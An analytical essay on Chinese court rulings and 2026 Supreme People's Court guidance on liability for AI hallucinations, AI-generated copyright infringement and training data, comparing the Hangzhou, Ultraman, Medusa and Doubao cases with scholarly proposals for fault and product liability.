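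CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* included the essential qualification, "not automatically", in its headline. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* also used "not automatically liable". It wrote that the user had relied on the false information, but the court found that the information had not affected his decision. Digital Watch and Sixth Tone both called the ruling a precedent, which overstates the authority of a district-level Chinese court's judgment. MLex's *China court weighs liability in first generative AI 'hallucination' dispute* (2026) used a more accurate phrase, "early judicial guidance".

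Among publications for lawyers, *In the News* (Tse, 2026), a round-up for China Law & Practice, led with the unenforceable pledge, which is the most entertaining part of the case but probably the least contested. Ivy Liang summarised the approach well as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". She also wrote that Chinese courts had "firmly anchored" generative AI liability in fault, which is a broad claim to base mainly on this case and the Ultraman litigation.

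### The case for product liability

Before the ruling, Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law had argued in *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024) that a product need not be a physical object. He holds that AI-generated information can be a product, and that whether a particular system counts as a product or a service depends on its type. He would judge defects partly by what the producer told users about the system and partly by how the system learns and changes after release.

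Zheng would also presume causation in favour of the injured person. When AI only assists someone, that person's own decision may break the link between the output and the harm. There is less room for this defence when the system replaces the human decision. In Liang's case, this distinction would probably favour the company, because the chatbot gave him information and the decision remained his.

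Zheng wanted China to draft an AI law alongside a revision of the Product Quality Law. The Hangzhou court had to apply the existing statutes, so its judgment does not refute him. His second article, *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024), proposes no-fault liability for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and ordinary fault for low-risk AI, whether the system is a product or a service. A chatbot answering questions about colleges might well fall outside the high-risk group, but if it counted as limited-risk, the company would have to prove that it had taken care.

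Chinese cases about cars show why the classification matters. Dai and colleagues compare the hallucination ruling with a judgment from Huaihua, in Hunan province, about an electric car's automatic emergency braking. The manual warned that the system only assisted the driver and could not replace one. The court still found that the system was less safe than a consumer could reasonably expect and posed an unreasonable danger, whereas in Hangzhou warnings helped to clear the chatbot's provider. The difference is defensible because braking has a definite purpose and can kill people, but it will be harder to defend as chatbots are built into cars and medical equipment.

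In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Hong Wu (2026) defends fault liability more fully than the court did. Wu argues that calling an AI activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability, which directly challenges schemes like Zheng's. Wu thinks fault lets a court examine what each party did and deal with different kinds of loss, but would avoid extending presumed fault too far.

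Wu accepts that victims struggle to obtain evidence, and proposes transparency duties and court disclosure procedures to help them. A user could then see the provider's records, but courts would not presume that the provider was careless. Even where an AI user's own conduct caused the harm, Wu would not let providers automatically escape liability by invoking the safe harbour or blaming the victim. Wu would also exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems from liability, while Zheng sees no need for a separate defence for open-source AI.

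Disclosure is the strongest part of Wu's case because it addresses the main practical weakness of fault liability. It would help less with small claims, where hiring an expert to interpret the records may cost more than the user could recover.

### What is an industry-standard measure?

The Xihua University article also rejects strict liability, but its abstract warns that the duty of care can make providers too cautious or let them escape responsibility. The Hangzhou test could have either effect. A provider must use the measures common in its industry and, according to Song and Wang, reach the market's average level of reliability. Xiao told Xinhua that the measures should also be proven effective. None of the published accounts gives an acceptable error rate or explains how a court should calculate the average.

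An industry average can also be low. The Xinhua report cites a Tsinghua University team's study, published in February 2025, that found hallucination rates above 19% in several popular models on a test of factual accuracy. If most of the market performed like that when Liang asked his question, a company could meet the average and still mislead users often. The standard should rise as models improve, but it gives a company no reason to do better than its competitors.

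Naming retrieval-augmented generation as an example helps only a little, because a system can retrieve the wrong documents, or find the college's official page and still produce an answer that contradicts it. The reports do not explain whether the court examined how well the technique worked for questions like Liang's, which would be a much stricter test than checking only whether the company had installed the usual tools.

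Formally, the user has to prove that these measures were missing or inadequate. In Liang's case, the company supplied evidence of its safeguards, and Ivy Liang advises other providers to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings for use in litigation. Such records will help a careful company defend itself, and could help a user show that a company was careless, but only if the user can get access to them. Even then, the user may have trouble proving causation, as Zhu notes in discussing false personal information.

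The standard is least clear where mistakes could do the most harm. Song and Wang report that the court expected higher technical standards and special protection from services in healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship, but they do not say what those measures are. General chatbots also receive medical questions, so it matters whether the higher duty depends on how a company markets its service or on what users ask. The court did require general services to give conspicuous warnings at the right moment when users ask professional questions about personal or property safety.

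Product liability may also return in these fields. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Healthcare AI 2025* that liability for injuries from defective medical AI depends on the type of system. In *Determining liability in first AI chatbot lawsuit*, Su discusses a teenager's death after conversations on Character.AI and notes that a companion chatbot's producer would face strict liability in China if the chatbot counted as a product.

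Song and Wang end by asking what extra safeguards a provider would owe if a hallucination caused mental harm or death, especially to a child or another vulnerable user. Part of the answer can be inferred from how the Hangzhou court treated financial loss. The court could not reject a claim for harm to life or health in the same way it rejected Liang's. The user would still have to prove fault, but a general notice that content is for reference only would look much less adequate.

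### Doubao and the cancelled flight

A complaint in May 2026 came closer to testing the ruling, because the user had acted on the answer. Sixth Tone's *AI Hallucinates Flight Refund, Sparking Memes in China* reported that he had cancelled a flight after Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, told him the fee would be 5%, when it was actually 40%. Doubao then generated an agreement to pay him 600 yuan, but no payment came. He wrote on social media that he had sued on 12 May, but later deleted the post. ByteDance did not respond to requests for comment, so the public account rests largely on his posts.

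The Hangzhou court's reasoning would probably defeat any claim based on the 600-yuan agreement, unless ByteDance had authorised Doubao to make such offers. The user has a stronger negligence claim than Liang had, because the user can point to a real payment and a decision that followed the wrong answer.

Even so, his loss may be smaller than it looks. According to 财通社's *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026), he needed to cancel because his plans had changed, and he did not check the airline's website. If he would have cancelled anyway, he would have paid the 40% fee even if Doubao had answered correctly. To show that Doubao caused the loss, he would need evidence that he would otherwise have taken the flight or found a cheaper way to change it.

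He would also have to prove fault. A court following the Hangzhou approach would ask what warning he saw and whether Doubao used the usual methods to look up current airline rules. 财富中文网's *字节的流量逻辑，为何在豆包这里失效了* (2026) reported in June that Doubao had begun adding warnings to answers about medicine, law, investment and psychology, while handling everyday questions as before. Its source was the chatbot's own replies, which are weak evidence of company policy. If the report is right, an answer about a cancellation fee might still carry no special warning, and a court would have to decide whether a few hundred yuan is a major enough interest to require one.

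A second Doubao case directly challenges general warnings. A man surnamed Shi, from Jiaxing in Zhejiang, asked Doubao when to bury his mother, who had died on 17 April 2026. It recommended 19 April as an auspicious day, but gave the opposite answer after the family had told relatives the date. A relative was badly hurt in a traffic accident soon after the funeral, and the family blamed the choice of day. Shi sued Doubao's operator for an apology and compensation.

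A court seems very unlikely to find that the burial date caused the accident. Shi's arguments about fault are more serious. At the hearing in the Jiashan county court, his side argued that general warnings were not enough and that the operator had not checked its sources. His side also objected to Doubao's standard terms, which make users responsible for the consequences of acting on its answers. The operator denied any fault. By 17 September 2026, 财通社 had found no reported outcome in either case.

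## What developers changed and how later courts ruled

Both Hangzhou rulings depended heavily on the precautions the company had taken, so law firms could easily turn the rulings into advice for clients. It is harder to show that the rulings changed what companies did, because regulators were pressing for some of the same precautions and the clearest changes came from companies that rights holders had already sued.

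### What law firms advised

Ran and colleagues, writing for Covington, suggest that providers consider stating in their user agreements who owns the output. They also suggest changing a model's design or varying its training data so that it produces fewer near-copies of protected works. If an infringing picture appears anyway, the provider can show a court that it tried to prevent it.

Their other suggestions include pop-up warnings against infringing copyright and a complaint procedure with published deadlines. The provider can warn, restrict or cut off users who misuse the service, and should keep records of what happened. Much of this comes from the Interim Measures, so a company that follows the advice may only be doing what regulators have required since 2023.

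Hogan Lovells draws its list of measures from the court rulings. The Hangzhou appeal court expected reasonable terms of use, user guides and effective monitoring, and the Guangzhou court wanted a complaint channel, risk warnings and labels on AI-generated content. The firm adds that a platform's duty should depend on its capacity to manage information, which suggests that a small platform might owe less than a large one.

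At Han Kun, Ye and colleagues concentrate on training data. They advise developers to sort the data by source and check it against two national standards:

- For open-source data, follow the licence or obtain authorisation.
- For data the company collects itself, keep collection records and respect websites' instructions to crawlers.
- For purchased data, sign a contract and check the seller's evidence of where the data came from.
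- For users' inputs, keep a record of their permission.

One standard also limits unlawful or harmful material to 5% of the data. Ye and colleagues note that the standards generally require authorisation for training data. A developer that follows them will have little need to rely on the Hangzhou court's lenient remark about training.

### What companies are known to have changed

The Ultraman platform began blocking and checking content after Xinchuanghua sued but before the court ruled, so the lawsuit explains these changes better than the judgment does. The court ordered further steps, but its order applied to only one company.

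The hallucination ruling required no changes because the provider won. The provider's warnings and retrieval system were in place before the judgment, and the court relied on them in clearing the company.

Ran and colleagues write that some providers state in their terms who owns the output and that some consider technical safeguards. They name no companies and give no dates, so their account does not show that the rulings changed anyone's behaviour.

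In June 2026, Doubao was reported to be giving warnings on medical, legal, investment and psychological questions. Six months earlier, the Hangzhou court had called for prominent warnings where major interests are at stake. The cancelled-flight story had also spread widely in May. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang Chenglong, 2026) reports that the national internet regulator began a four-month campaign in late April against problems including AI-generated false information. Any of these could have prompted the warnings.

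### The labelling rules

The labelling rules may also explain changes since 2025. The internet regulator and three other government departments issued them in March 2025, a month after the Hangzhou court publicised the Ultraman ruling, and they took effect on 1 September. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), providers must attach both visible and hidden labels when they generate content; platforms that distribute it must check uploaded files for the hidden label and add a prominent warning to confirmed or suspected AI content; and users must declare that they used AI when they publish the result.

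A company that added labels in autumn 2025 was therefore probably obeying a regulation, regardless of the Ultraman ruling. The rules are a weaker explanation for new copyright filters or warnings about medical answers, because labelling content as AI-generated does not make it lawful or accurate.

Breaking the labelling rules can also matter in a private lawsuit. In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a user who had made defamatory AI videos about a deceased livestreaming host, whose agency had sued over its own reputation. According to China Daily, the user had broken existing regulations by failing to label the videos and cite sources, and the court ordered an apology and compensation. The ruling gives some support to Cheng Xiao's view that breaching a regulation can help establish fault. But the defendant was a user who had published falsehoods, so the case is weak evidence of how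 courts would treat a provider that only failed to add a label.

### The Medusa ruling

The Shanghai court's ruling on Medusa, a character in the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, gives a better idea of which precautions protect a platform. A user surnamed Li used more than twenty images of her to train a LoRA model on an AI platform. The model passed the platform's automatic review, and Li published it for others to use. The OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* reproduces a detailed report on the case by the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald.

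On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court ordered Li to pay the rights holder 30,000 yuan for its losses and 20,000 yuan for its enforcement costs, but cleared the platform. The facts resembled those in the Ultraman case, but this platform had taken more care before anyone sued.

| Factor | Ultraman platform | Medusa platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the LoRA models | Users | A user, Li |
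| Promotion | Ultraman models on the homepage | An anime section; no homepage promotion of Medusa reported |
| Fame of the character | Made the infringement easier to recognise | No finding reported |
| Income | Memberships and points; rewards for users who shared models | No finding reported |
| Review of uploads | User agreement said there would be none | Automatic review before publication |
| Complaint channel | No clear evidence of one in an obvious place | Already in place |
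| Response to the lawsuit | Blocked some content and began intellectual property checks | Removed all Medusa models and updated its keyword filter |
| Defendants | Platform only | Platform and user |
| Outcome | Platform paid 30,000 yuan | User paid 50,000 yuan; platform paid nothing |

According to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the Medusa platform had also given users notices and passed on the rights holder's complaint. The court concluded that the platform had taken the necessary measures and was not at fault.

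Both platforms acted against infringing content after the lawsuits began. The Hangzhou court took this as evidence that the platform could have acted sooner, while the Shanghai court counted it towards finding that the platform had met its duty. The platforms' earlier precautions probably explain much of the difference. Promotion may also matter, because a platform that puts a famous character on its homepage can hardly claim not to have noticed it. The published accounts do not rank these factors, so a company cannot assume that a complaint button and a filter would have spared the Ultraman platform from liability.

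The court gave the platform credit for having a review process, even though the automatic review had let the Medusa model through. It judged the platform's effort, much as the Hangzhou court did when it considered the chatbot's accuracy. This approach is good for platforms, but it could reward a filter that catches very little unless courts also ask how well the filter works.

Cheng Nian, a lawyer the newspaper interviewed, recommended that platforms screen the names, tags and sample images of models that users submit. He also recommended reminding users, when they train a model, that they need permission to use the material. In his view, a platform that creates a section for a particular character may become a content provider rather than a technology provider. The Medusa platform's general anime section did not make it a content provider.

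### Fault becomes the national default

The Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings came from local courts, and the highest of these was the intermediate court that upheld the Ultraman ruling. The 2026 Opinions guide courts across the country in applying existing law, although Sarah Zhao, a lawyer at Rimon Law, stresses that they are a policy document and not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation.

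The official text, which the Supreme People's Court (2026) published in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, makes ordinary fault liability the default for harm involving AI unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. Article 3 then lists what judges should consider when deciding whether someone was at fault:

- how and where people use the AI, and how autonomously it acts;
- how transparent the technology and the information about it are;
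- the potential risks and how far they extend;
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how well users could foresee and control the harm.

The Opinions also tell courts to distinguish general models from specialised ones, and open-source models from closed ones. Article 3 does not rank its factors, so different courts could rule differently on a provider with good safeguards but an opaque, risky system.

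In *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang, vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains that physical AI products such as self-driving cars can fall under product liability, while generative AI that mainly produces information normally falls under fault liability. On his reading, even a medical or financial application only has to meet a higher duty of care. This supports the Hangzhou court's choice of fault liability for chatbots and leaves any no-fault rule for high-risk AI services, such as the one Zheng proposes, to the legislature.

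### Do the Opinions cover hallucinations?

The Supreme People's Court's launch statement lists infringement through "AI hallucinations" among the problems it wanted to address, but the relevant provision, Article 7, would not have helped Liang. It covers automatically generated content that harms another person's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. Once the victim gives notice, the provider must promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the infringing output. A provider that fails to do so is liable for the harm.

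If a chatbot tells people that a named teacher has a criminal record, the teacher can send the provider proof of identity and preliminary evidence that the statement is false and damaging, and the provider must then act. An error about a campus or a refund date harms no one's reputation or privacy, so a user who loses money because of it would have to rely on the general fault rule in Article 3.

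Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) makes this distinction easy to miss because it describes hallucinations as false or inaccurate information, then moves straight to the notice rule. Readers could conclude that reporting any factual mistake triggers the provider's duty under Article 7.

Article 7 borrows from the safe harbour for online platforms. Si Yanli, deputy head of the top court's research office, explained that providers cannot foresee what users will enter and cannot review every result, but must act after a notice in some circumstances (Lv, 2026, *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*). Sun adds that victims need not supply a web address, because a generated answer may not have one. If a user deliberately prompted the harmful content, the provider may also have to block the prompts.

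This is close to Xiong's argument for adapting the existing safe harbour, although he was writing about copyright. He also wanted users to be able to contest a notice, which Article 7 does not provide for. A provider may therefore block more than it needs to in order to avoid liability.

Providers cannot always wait for a notice, however. In *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, a People's Court Daily article on the drafting, Jiang Peishan (2026) reports that the top court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body for trials, said courts might still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code when a provider ignores obvious infringement. That article covers platforms that knew or should have known about their users' infringement. The Opinions have no separate provision on this point, but the committee's position leaves room for courts to find constructive knowledge, as one did against the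 Ultraman platform.

The same article mentions a second hallucination case, in which a court imposed liability after an AI generated false criminal allegations. It gives no details of the court or its reasoning, so the case can't be compared closely with Liang's. But a false criminal allegation can damage a person's reputation, while Liang claimed only financial loss.

### Who must produce the training records

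Under the Opinions, courts in copyright cases should match each party's responsibility to its control and its duty of care. Li Jian, who heads the top court's intellectual property division, said at the launch that judges applying this test should consider the technology and business model, each party's part in generating the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions the parties took and who profited. Liu Yan (2026) reported his explanation for China Youth Daily in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*.

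Li also described how the burden of producing evidence shifts. The rights holder must first show that the AI generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works, supported by scientific theory if necessary.

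This could have mattered in a case like the Guangzhou one, where the court inferred from Ultraman's fame that the defendant could have had access to the original. But the Guangzhou defendant only passed prompts to another company's model, and a provider in that position may have no training records to produce. The duty Li described falls on developers, so a rights holder may need to bring the model's developer into the case.

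Sun describes a broader evidence rule for AI disputes. If a party controls electronic data and refuses to hand it over without good reason, the court may presume that the other side's claim about it is true. The rule could help ordinary users with the problem Wu wanted disclosure procedures to solve, though small claims may still not be worth bringing.

### The copyright questions left open

The Opinions do not decide whether AI-generated content can have copyright or whether developers may train models on protected works without permission. Li said that views on both questions differed greatly during the drafting. According to Jiang Peishan, the top court plans to guide judges through reference cases and answers to their questions until it is ready to set a rule.

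Earlier judgments show why agreement is difficult. In the Medusa case, the court found that the user, Li, had contributed too little creative input for the pictures to count as works. Ran and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a user had repeatedly revised prompts, adjusted settings and selected results, and the court found that the image could qualify for copyright. The two rulings are compatible, but judges must still decide how much prompting is enough.

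Ye and colleagues contrast the Hangzhou court's lenient remark about training with the Shanghai court's Medusa ruling, which held that the user, Li, had infringed the reproduction right. They read the Shanghai judgment as treating the assembly of a training set as unauthorised copying. The two rulings conflict less than this contrast suggests. Although the Hangzhou court was lenient about training in general, it ordered the deletion of LoRA models that reproduced Ultraman, and Li had trained the same kind of model to reproduce Medusa. Neither judgment settles whether a developer may train a general model on millions of protected works.

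### Industry fears and the Hangzhou rulings' influence

Shen Weixing, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for intelligent rule of law, told the state broadcaster in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the biggest dispute in drafting the Opinions was over innovation, as many people feared that new rules would obstruct technology and industry. He compared the Opinions to a seat belt and said fault liability would keep companies from being constantly penalised. He also pointed to an exemption for open-source developers.

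That exemption is narrower than Shen's phrase "open source is exempt" implies. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) explains that courts may exempt someone who provides free, open-source code modules and has publicly explained their functions and safety risks. In other open-source cases, judges weigh factors such as the licence and the security measures.

The adjudication committee was also less protective of industry than Shen's account might suggest. Jiang Peishan reports that the committee wanted courts to restrain companies' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. Shen's account and Li Jian's are compatible, since people could both worry about innovation and disagree about copyright. But given the committee's comments, the Opinions are hard to read simply as a concession to AI companies.

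The final text, like the Hangzhou rulings, favours fault liability and weighs precautions, control and profit, but neither Jiang Peishan nor the launch statement credits the Hangzhou court. Jiang mentions the country's first hallucination case only as one that attracted wide public discussion, without naming the court, and the launch statement refers generally to judicial experience. The drafters studied cases in the People's Court Case Database, common questions from judges and foreign law, and consulted local courts, companies and scholars. Any of these could have led them to the same rules.

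Sarah Zhao expects courts to judge companies partly by how they manage training data, maintain safeguards, keep technical records and respond to complaints. Records of where training data came from may therefore matter in litigation as well as for regulatory compliance. But she warns that these records will not resolve the copyright questions. A developer could document every work it used and still not know whether it needed permission.
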